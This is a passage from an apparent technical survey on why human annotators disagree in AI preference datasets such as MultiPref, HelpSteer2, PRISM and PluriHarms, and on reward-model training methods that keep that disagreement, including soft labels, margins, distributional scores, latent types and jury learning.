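| Everyone judges 10 shared items and 10 of their own | 510 | Precise splits on the shared items, and averages over the rest | Which of the other 500 items divide people |

Separate groups are convenient to organise, but they leave annotators in different groups with no items in common. If the developer shuffles the assignments so that each annotator shares items with many others, the same 1,000 judgements can link the whole pool. The developer can also choose who overlaps. In MultiPref, as *ResponseRank* describes it, four people judged each pair: two with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups on identical responses. *ResponseRank* also warns that randomly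 sampling comparisons from such a dataset can leave some annotators with only one. A developer who wants a smaller training set should therefore remove all the comparisons from some annotators.

For training data, the mixed design is usually the best compromise, because it covers many topics and still measures some disagreements well. The shared items should mostly be ones that depend on people's own beliefs. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* offers a scale that can help identify them. The scale starts with things anyone can observe, such as the number of words in a document. The middle covers patterns that guidelines can define but that still leave room for doubt, such as what an ambiguous picture contains. The other end covers judgements that depend on a person's background and convictions, such as whether a remark is sexist.

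The developer should choose some of the shared items at random, because items picked only for looking divisive would exaggerate how much people disagree across the whole dataset. Ten shared items are too few to compare two individuals, since two people answering at random would agree on at least seven of them 17% of the time. A larger budget allows more shared items. With 100,000 judgements, a developer could use 5% to have 50 people judge each of 100 shared items and still have 95,000 items with one judgement each.

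## Telling error from real disagreement

A 60–40 split between responses A and B can come from two different kinds of population. In the first, each person has a 60% chance of choosing A and decides afresh each time. In the second, 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. In both populations, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time. Researchers can tell the populations apart by asking the same people again, because people in the first match their own earlier answer only 52% of the time, while people in the second always match it.

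Real populations are usually mixtures. When there are two possible answers, the share of disagreement that comes from wavering is

(1 − test–retest consistency) / (1 − agreement between different people)

The formula divides how often people contradict themselves by how often two people contradict each other. The result is 0.48/0.48, or 100%, for the wavering population and zero for the divided one. If one person in five firmly prefers A and the rest choose at random, A still gets 60% of the votes. People then repeat their answer 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), so wavering accounts for 0.40/0.48, or 83%, of the disagreement. The formula assumes that people have forgotten their first answer. If they remember it, they will seem more settled than they are.

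Few preference datasets contain repeated items, so researchers have mostly had to look for the causes of disagreement in other ways.

### Ten causes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues read pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators had preferred opposite responses, and judged what had caused each split. They developed ten categories of cause from 100 randomly chosen pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

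| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | Whether "Pretend you are a postgresql server" asks for a description or an imitation | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
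| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a sum written in garbled characters | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
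| Two kinds of refusal | How to reject a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Refusals are much more common in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from data Anthropic collected by having people provoke a model.

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. This fits the table, where 86% of MultiPref's split pairs and 76% of HelpSteer2's involve no error. Such factors plausibly explain the disagreement over the necklace question too, since some people want a quick answer and others want a list of things to consider.

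But the samples are small, so a figure of 44% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 14 with 50. The researchers also assigned the causes without asking the annotators, and they coded only pairs on which annotators had split. Responses often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split. We also can't use the table to tell the wavering population from the divided one, because an annotator who prefers the long answer one day and the short one the next also produces a disagreement about length.

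### The same students, asked in two ways

How a question is asked may matter as much as the responses being judged. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 items from Anthropic's helpful–harmless data, with two students per item. In one task, they rated one response at a time from 1 to 5. In the other, the same students saw both responses to a prompt, chose the better one or neither, and said how large the difference was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

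The students agreed with one another about equally well in both tasks, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for rating and 0.43 for choosing, but they disagreed about different items in each. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two tasks was 0.25, where 1 would mean that the items were the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

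The students' agreement with themselves complicates this conclusion. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting a tie as a separate answer. Two different students doing the choosing task agreed 59% of the time. By this measure, changing the task altered the answers about as much as changing the person did. Many of the mismatches involved ties, and outright reversals were less common within one student (12%) than between two students doing the choosing task (19%). But no student did the same task twice. If students had also matched themselves only 60% of the time when repeating a task, their inconsistency alone could explain the low overlap.

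Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried removing the ambiguous items, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. Agreement between students on the choosing task rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.72, but the students' agreement with themselves across the two tasks rose only from 60% to 62%. Because the ambiguous items in the two tasks overlapped so little, most of the items removed from one task would have stayed in the other.

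The study provides less evidence on whether the choice of annotators matters, because it compared the students only with language models of up to eight billion parameters. The overlap between the items that divided the students and those that divided the models was below 0.07, but the overlap between two groups of people might be much higher.

### Answers without a settled preference

PRISM contains a few accidental repeats, in which a participant scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once. One participant typed "Hello" three times, received the same greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

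Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which such scores were at least 15 points apart, and sorted them into four kinds:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases) are answers from people who have no preference but have to say something. The political scientist Philip Converse described them in 1964, after finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers.
- Constructed preferences (14 cases) are opinions that people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received an 87 and a 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
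- Measurement artefacts (4 cases) come from confusion or inattention. One participant gave a 91 to a reply that merely repeated the user's words.
- Unsettled but real views account for the last case, in which someone gave a 63 and an 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues analysed only the repeats with large differences. They also classified a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it, so it isn't surprising that every unstable score for a greeting fell into that category. But PRISM participants often saw several models' replies side by side, so some may have scored a greeting relative to the others on the screen.

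The wider figures are also hard to interpret. For near-identical PRISM items, gaps of at least 15 points appear in 20% of 683 pairs in the main results, but in 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. If the larger set includes different models' replies to the same prompt, many of those gaps are reasonable reactions to different text.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of these prompts that, in their view, made the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring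 alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate a reactor's boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

Such a reversal is hard to defend as a considered view. Smaller gaps may be legitimate, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and the annotators may have seen real differences between them. The annotators rated the two reactor prompts 80 and 65 on average.

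Neither test can detect annotators who interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, because each of them may apply their own interpretation consistently.

### What the harm filter removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts the average rating by about 13 points. They obtained these figures as follows:

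1. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy.
2. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers measured how much the person's ratings varied. They divided this by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 meant that the ratings were no more alike within a theme than across themes.
3. They split the annotators at the median ratio and called the upper half inconsistent.
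4. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt, from the whole pool or from one half, and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line.

The filter therefore removed about 50 of the 100 annotators. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half moves the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. Majority labels changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two counts together, although a developer would use only one of these filters.

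The larger problem is that the ratio relies on variation between different prompts on one theme, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues built those prompts to differ in harm, starting from versions that a language model wrote at 11 levels from harmless to clearly harmful.

An annotator who gives 20 to a harmless question about children and 90 to a request for help in hurting a child, and who makes the same distinction for privacy, is judging each request by what it asks. This annotator has a ratio of about 1, so the filter removes them as inconsistent. An annotator who gives 90 to everything about children and 30 to everything about privacy is judging only by topic, but the filter keeps them because their ratio is zero.

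Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2%. They caution that the study was designed so that most of the variation lay between prompts, which limited how much differences between annotators could explain.

The filter mainly removed permissive annotators, because those with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, though the same pattern would also appear if the filter were removing a point of view. They say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

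### Taste and wavering can coexist

The two accounts mostly concern different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked how the responses differed when annotators split, while Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether the same person would give the same answer again. The length of the necklace answers could divide people even if many of those people would choose differently next week. The data also differ. A PRISM participant can change a score from 85 to 63 and still prefer the same response, whereas MultiPref recorded only which response people preferred and whether by a little or a lot.

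The accounts conflict over how much disagreement reflects lasting preferences. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "individual predilections", which suggests stable tastes, but they didn't test whether the tastes were stable. Ghafouri and colleagues claim that much current practice treats noise as signal, but they have no reliable estimate of how much. The obvious experiment is to have the same annotators judge MultiPref's split pairs again. If two different annotators agree on half of those pairs and each repeats their own choice 90% of the time, wavering accounts for a fifth of the disagreement (0.1/0.5). If they repeat it only 60% of the time, the share rises to four-fifths.

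Until someone runs that experiment, patterns across many items provide some indirect evidence. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation in labels into item difficulty, each annotator's general tendency, and how particular annotators align with each other. In its case study, annotators had stable tendencies, and certain pairs consistently agreed or consistently diverged. Random inconsistency would not produce such stable patterns. This is good evidence that stable disagreement exists, but one case study can't show how common it is in preference data.

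### Why Dawid–Skene penalises a consistent minority

When developers have no repeated items, they can estimate an annotator's reliability from how often that person agrees with the others. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each item has one true label. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at the truth.
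2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match these guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with higher accuracy.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the guesses stop changing.

When two labels are equally likely, the vote of an annotator with accuracy a has weight ln(a/(1 − a)). An annotator who is right half the time has a weight of zero because their answers contain no information.

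Suppose ten annotators judge 200 pairs of responses. On 150 pairs they all agree. On the other 50, six always prefer the longer response and four always prefer the shorter one. The longer response wins the majority on each of these, so the six match the majority on every pair and the four match it on 150 of 200, or 75%. With the six capped at 99% to keep the weights finite, each of their votes has a weight of 4.6, compared with 1.1 for each of the other four. On a disputed pair, the longer response leads by 27.6 to 4.4. The model therefore turns a 60–40 difference in taste into odds of more than ten billion to one that the longer response is correct.

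An annotator who answers half the pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest would also match the majority about 75% of the time, so the method would give this person the same weight as the four who like short answers.

The minority does even worse when most pairs are disputed. With only 25 unanimous pairs and the same 50 disputed ones, the four would match the majority a third of the time. Their weight would be negative (−0.69), so each of their votes for the shorter response would count as evidence for the longer one.

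The pattern of disagreement can help tell the two apart. Careless mistakes are scattered over all the pairs, while the four annotators differ from the others only on certain pairs, and always in the same direction. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to look for such patterns, removing noisy answers while trying to preserve systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the right labels better than traditional aggregation.

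This should help most when opinions follow the backgrounds the developer recorded. A minority scattered across all the groups could still look like noise. People who like short answers, for example, may come from every age group and country. Orlikowski and colleagues found that real demographic groups predicted individuals' toxicity judgements no better than random groups did.

### The case for removing disagreement

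Dawid and Skene's assumption that each item has one correct label is right for many items. If four annotators in ten prefer an answer with the wrong drug dose, the developer should not train a model to treat the dose as a matter of taste. The assumption is also right when annotators are applying a shared rule, such as a company's definition of hate speech. An annotator may be right to object to the rule, but should not protest by labelling posts against it, because nobody can tell the protest from a misreading.

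Errors also hide real minorities. If one annotator in ten clicks at random between two responses, an item on which everyone else agrees will appear to have a 5% minority. A developer who keeps every judgement out of respect for dissent can't tell this item from one on which 5% of people sincerely object.

Tired or inattentive annotators can make many such errors. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a project on political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in which kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over successive batches. Annotators had always confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, because political criticism in Setswana is often indirect. The study treats this confusion as real ambiguity. But in the later batches, annotators confused every pair of labels more often, which the study attributes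 partly to people labelling without much thought. A developer who kept all the disagreement from those batches would record fatigue along with ambiguity.

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most people make, so for factual items the developer should check the answer against a reliable source or ask an expert. When annotators disagree about how to apply a rule, the developer should first find out whether the rule covers the case. If it doesn't, the annotators have found a gap in the rule, and removing the minority's labels would hide it.

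### A procedure for sorting disagreements

The first step is to have each annotator judge some items twice. For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, five annotators judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgement, so repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. For datasets that many people will use, they suggest repeating 20–30% after one or two weeks. Spreading the repeats over the whole project also helps reveal fatigue.

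They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate individual consistency reliably, but many annotators don't judge enough items for that. At a repeat rate of 5%, the average MultiPref annotator would have about 11 repeats and the average HelpSteer2 annotator about four. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. If a developer requires 15 matches out of 20, someone choosing between two responses at random will pass only 2% of the time, but someone whose true consistency is 80% will fail about 20% of the time. It is safer to use repeats mainly to measure consistency across the whole pool or for a type of item, and to exclude individuals only for very poor results.

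The next step is to reword some questions without changing their meaning. For example, "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy would change its meaning. The test needs no extra judgements if the developer gives each version to a different random group. Giving both versions to the same people takes more judgements but shows whose answers change. Repeating the original wording shows how often people change their answers even when the question stays the same, so the developer doesn't mistake those changes for an effect of the rewording.

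The developer should also swap the order of the two responses in about half of the repeats. An annotator who always clicks the response on the left will seem perfectly consistent if the order stays the same but will contradict themselves whenever it is swapped.

After these checks, the developer can ask people on both sides of a split for their reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and those who gave the same kind of reason were highly likely to choose the same label. Reasons are especially useful for showing that annotators interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, which the other checks miss. They are less useful for detecting non-attitudes, because people can invent a reason for an arbitrary choice.

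The developer can then classify the disagreement and decide what to do with it.

| What the checks show | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stay the same, and the reasons concern the responses | Real disagreement | Keep every judgement |
| Answers stay the same, but people understood the question differently | Different readings | Clarify the question and ask again |
| Answers change with the wording or order | A judgement that depends on presentation | Ask about specific qualities, or average over several versions |
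| Answers change on a plain repeat | A weak preference or none | Offer a tie option and give the item less weight |
| Answers contradict a fact or a clear rule | Error | Correct the label |

The categories overlap, and some unstable answers are still worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. Stable answers can also be worthless, for example when an annotator always picks the shorter response to finish sooner.

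Finally, before removing anything, the developer should compare the people the filter would remove with those it would keep, on both demographics and answers. A demographic comparison, like the one for the quality filter in DICES, is necessary but not enough. In PluriHarms, demographic traits hardly predicted who would fall into the inconsistent half, yet that half was much more permissive.

Developers can also test a filter by removing the same number of annotators at random as the filter did, many times, and counting how many majority labels change. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how many of their 17 changed labels were due to the filter rather than close votes that would have changed anyway. If a filter changes many more labels than random removal does, and always in the same direction, the developer should read a sample of the removed judgements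 before deciding they are errors. The published dataset should still include those judgements, marked with the reason for their removal, so that others can restore them.

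## Training reward models that keep the disagreement

After a developer corrects the errors in a dataset, training can still lose the disagreement that remains. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, which can't show that people judge it differently. To keep this information, researchers have tried recording in the label how annotators split, giving each response a range of scores, inferring what type of person is judging, and modelling annotators or groups separately.

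### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the winner of a comparison with the share of annotators who preferred it. Suppose a share p preferred A to B. Let g be the reward gap rA − rB, and let σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to A. The loss, called cross-entropy, is

L(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g))

Its slope is σ(g) − p. The loss falls as g grows while the model underestimates A's share, and rises once the model overestimates it. The single minimum is therefore where σ(g) = p, which gives

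g = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 60–40 split gives the gap of 0.41 from the bear-story example, and a 90–10 split gives a gap of 2.20. Training on each vote as a separate example has the same minimum, because each vote for A adds to the first term and each vote for B adds to the second. A developer who has the individual votes can therefore use the existing algorithm.

Small panels cause problems when they are unanimous. If all three annotators choose A, p is 1 and, as with a majority label, no finite gap minimises the loss. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote for each response, which turns three out of three into four out of five and gives a gap of 1.39.

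The loss depends only on p, not on who voted which way. Even if the dataset identifies annotators, the reward model gets no training signal about whether the same people are often in the minority.

Training on shares has worked well where many people labelled each item. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model state a probability for each possible label and rewarded it for coming close to the share of annotators who chose it. In one test, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and each item had 100 annotators. The distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.375 before training. It rose to 0.477 after training on majority labels and fell to 0.181 after training on shares. Training on shares also predicted the majority label more often than training on majority labels did, 77% of the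 time against 70%.

The gain was much smaller on recordings of emotional speech with 5 to 12 annotators each, where the distance fell from 0.580 with majority labels to 0.544 with shares. Wu and colleagues also multiply the reward on contested items and credit this with part of the improvement. But under their formula the multiplier should nearly cancel out, because the training algorithm divides each item's rewards by their spread. Both tasks have a fixed list of labels, so the results may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers.

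### Contested pairs still get wide gaps

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with merged labels and once with every annotator's label, and tested each on 500 new pairs. The models trained on every label gave contested pairs reward gaps similar to those for pairs where annotators agreed. If the derivation above carried over to new pairs, the gaps on contested pairs would have been small.

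Training on every label made the models less confident. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the Bradley–Terry model gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 79% when trained on majority labels and 67% when trained on all labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average fell from 66% to 58%. This general drop in confidence doesn't help distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

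To measure that ability, Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. With a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement, all four reward models tested did slightly worse than guessing. The Bradley–Terry models scored 0.458 on MultiPref with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels, and two much larger public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400.

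A likely explanation is that the derivation lets every pair have its own gap, while a real reward model has to predict the gap for a new pair from the text. If most people like detail, a detailed answer earns a high score, even on a question where detail divides people. To do better, the model would have to learn which questions are divisive, which may take far more than the roughly 10,000 pairs in each dataset.

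### Margins

A developer who has only one vote per pair can estimate the disagreement and build it into the loss. Padmakumar and colleagues subtract a margin m from the gap:

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m), with m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

Here k is the number of votes for one of the responses, out of n. The margin is 0 for a five–five split, 0.2 for six–four and 1 for a unanimous vote. A six–four pair therefore reaches the same loss at a gap of 1.2 as a unanimous pair reaches at a gap of 2, so training widens the gap less strongly for the contested pair. With one recorded winner, however, the loss still keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum at any finite gap, so the gap has no particular relation to the true split.

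The training data had no repeated votes, so the researchers had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times. They tested the reward model on the 150 pairs and human estimates from their forced-choice study. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. Results were mixed across the six source datasets. The correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM but fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on a set of web questions. With 25 pairs from each source, chance could explain many of these changes.

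The formula is also flawed because the margin depends on how united the simulated judges are, but not on which response they prefer. If the human annotator chose A and all ten simulated judges chose B, the margin is 1, and the reward model is trained as if A had won unanimously. Simulated votes may not match people's anyway, so a developer with real votes should use soft labels.

### Scores with a spread

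Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model never sees, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. Their method gives each response a distribution of scores that represents how the score varies with the hidden context. In the simpler version, response A has a mean μA and a standard deviation sA. If scores are normally distributed and independent,

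P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded choices. A second version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed score levels. It can represent a response that half the annotators love and half hate, which a normal curve can't.

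The win rate of one pair fixes only the ratio of the mean difference to the combined standard deviation, so it cannot show whether the means are close or the spread is large. A win rate of 60% needs a ratio of 0.25, which could come from a mean difference of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or from a difference of about 1 with a standard deviation of 4. Further evidence can separate the two cases. In the table below, B and C have means of 0 and −1 and a variance of 0.5 each, so B beats C 84% of the time.

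| | A has a small spread | A has a large spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of A | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| Variance of A | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 60% |
| Prefer A to C | 89% | 69% |
| Call A and B a tie, if allowed | 37% | 10% |
| Find A significantly better than B | 11% | 45% |
| Find B significantly better than A | 4% | 27% |

A large spread pulls A's win rate towards 50% against every other response, so comparing A with a third response, C, reveals the spread. But most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the model has to learn about spread from similar responses to other prompts.

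Zhang and colleagues use the information in the last three rows. Their mean-and-variance model treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They fit the predicted shares of these labels to the actual shares. They also drop the assumption that the two answers' scores are independent, since an annotator who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. The variance of the difference becomes sA² + sB² − 2ρsAsB, where the correlation ρ is higher when more annotators called the pair a tie.

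| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, loss of Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
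| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new loss raised the score for detecting contested MultiPref pairs by 0.16, to 0.615, without reducing accuracy, which is how often the model predicts an individual annotator's choice. But the original score was worse than guessing, and at 0.615 the model still ranks a pair that annotators agreed on as more contested than one they disagreed on almost two times in five. That is good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for deciding that a particular question divides people.

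Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their own version on Anthropic's helpful–harmless data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They mixed the two halves without labelling them for the model, then measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the response explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the conflicting standards in the mixed data. Those standards came from two sets of instructions, though, and a conflict between two groups of people with different values might be harder to detect.

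A developer can also use the spread of scores to make the model more cautious. The researchers compared safe and harmful responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The version with fixed score levels preferred it 32% of the time when the researchers scored each response by its average, but 13% of the time when they used its first percentile, a value near the bottom of its range. This version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

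Scoring by the first percentile effectively gives the harshest judges a veto. A veto makes sense when the response explains how to make a weapon. But if the response is a religious reply to a grieving user, it would let the few people who strongly dislike such replies overrule everyone who wants one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by their average value to people from comparisons alone, however many it uses. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the others badly need to know about it. The comparisons record only how many people are on each side, and standard training in effect ranks the responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. Estimating how much the grant matters to the minority requires either graded answers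 or an assumption such as the normal curve.

### Inferring a person's type

A spread shows that people differ over a response, but not whether the people who dislike it also dislike the next one. Latent-preference models look for such patterns by assuming that each person has a hidden type. The model infers the type from several of the person's choices:

P(type | choices) ∝ P(type) × P(first choice | type) × P(second choice | type) × …

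Suppose 60% of people pick the longer of two answers 80% of the time, and the other 40% pick it 20% of the time. Longer answers win 56% of comparisons overall. If a new user picks the shorter answer once, the probability that they belong to the first group falls from 60% to 27%. If they pick the shorter answer in three of four comparisons, it falls to 9%, and the probability that they will pick the longer answer next time falls from 56% to 25%.

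Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the two types with a list of numbers, z. One network reads some of a person's comparisons and estimates a probability distribution q for their z. The reward model then scores each response for that z. Training minimises

−E[ Σ ln σ(r(winner, z) − r(loser, z)) ] + c × KL(q, prior)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over values of z weighted by their probability under q. The second term, scaled by c, grows as q moves away from the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any choices. It helps prevent one or two comparisons from producing an overconfident estimate of someone's preferences.

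PAL, which Chen and colleagues also published in 2024, describes each person as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. Barreto and colleagues (2025) instead give each person their own weights on a shared set of features. *PrefMoE* assigns different preferences to different components of the model.

All these methods require data showing which choices came from the same person. In the example above, one choice from each person would show only that longer answers win 56% of the time, which would also happen if everyone had the same 56% chance of choosing the longer answer. With two choices from each person, 68% of people would pick the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times, compared with 51% if everyone were alike.

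There is little evidence that such types exist among real annotators. Zhang and colleagues point out that the work on variational preference learning and PAL relied on simulated disagreement, with features and frequencies that the researchers chose. A model may find two groups when a researcher has created some users who like long answers and others who like short ones, but real annotators may not fall into a few types.

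A model may predict choices well by picking up something other than values. Wu and Bodhwani warn that an inferred component need not correspond to a stable value or a social group. It might represent people who read "helpful" as "friendly", or people who usually choose the response on the left. They suggest checking whether the same components reappear when the model is trained on resampled data, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they add any information beyond simple descriptors or a few earlier answers. If a developer labels a component "traditional", people should confirm that the label fits.

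### Separate scores for annotators and groups

With enough judgements from each person, a developer can dispense with types and give annotator i a separate score:

P(i prefers A to B) = σ(ri(A) − ri(B)), with ri(A) = wi · f(A)

A shared language model turns response A into a list of features, f(A), and each annotator i has their own weights, wi. Orlikowski and colleagues' toxicity model had a similar design.

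In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues (2022) use predictions about individuals to make a decision. The developer specifies who should sit on a jury, the model predicts how each juror would judge a new item, and the system combines the verdicts. The developer of the landlords' chatbot could ask for six landlords and six tenants, then see how the result changes with twelve tenants, without retraining. Setting the jury's make-up can also correct for a lopsided annotator pool, much as post-stratification does.

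A simulated jury can still only represent the views of people in the dataset. If only three annotators come from a group, drawing a hundred jurors from that group repeats those three people's tastes. The predictions are also weak for annotators who made few judgements.

Modelling groups instead of individuals needs less data from each person, but it assumes that members of a group judge alike. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Wu and Bodhwani note that if every component has equal weight, splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence, even when people's preferences stay the same.

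### How Ali and colleagues compared groups and training choices

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on different groups' ratings and tried different ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany, with seven not giving a country. The sample had similar numbers of men and women but was less balanced by race and political leaning, with 748 White and 138 Black participants, and 587 people who leaned liberal and 208 who leaned conservative.

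Each participant rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three people rating each response. The prompts all concerned gender. The responses came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Ratings of the same response differed 85% of the time, counting even one-point differences such as a 4 and a 5.

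The paper describes men as rating responses 18% less toxic than women did. This figure is easy to misread because it is a reduction in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82). If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, a comparable man has a 45% chance. If a White participant has a 50% chance of finding a response emotionally aware, a Black participant has a 59% chance, and if a liberal has a 50% chance of finding it so, a comparable conservative has a 56% chance.

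Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They used higher-rated responses as the preferred examples for DPO and lower-rated responses as the rejected ones. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' outputs, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as present or absent. Its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

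| Groups compared | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings against men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' ratings against conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White participants' ratings against Black participants' | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |

These differences are small but statistically significant, so the choice of annotators affected the models. They don't show that any group's ratings are better. Black and conservative participants had recognised emotional awareness in more of the original responses. The models trained on their ratings may express it in ways that GPT-4o-mini misses, but nobody asked Black or conservative participants to judge those models.

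In the next experiments, the researchers used everyone's toxicity ratings and changed how they prepared them. The table shows how much toxicity fell compared with the untrained models.

| Preparation of the ratings | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First person's rating only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | 0.039 |
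| Every rating kept, reduced to three points | 0.225 |
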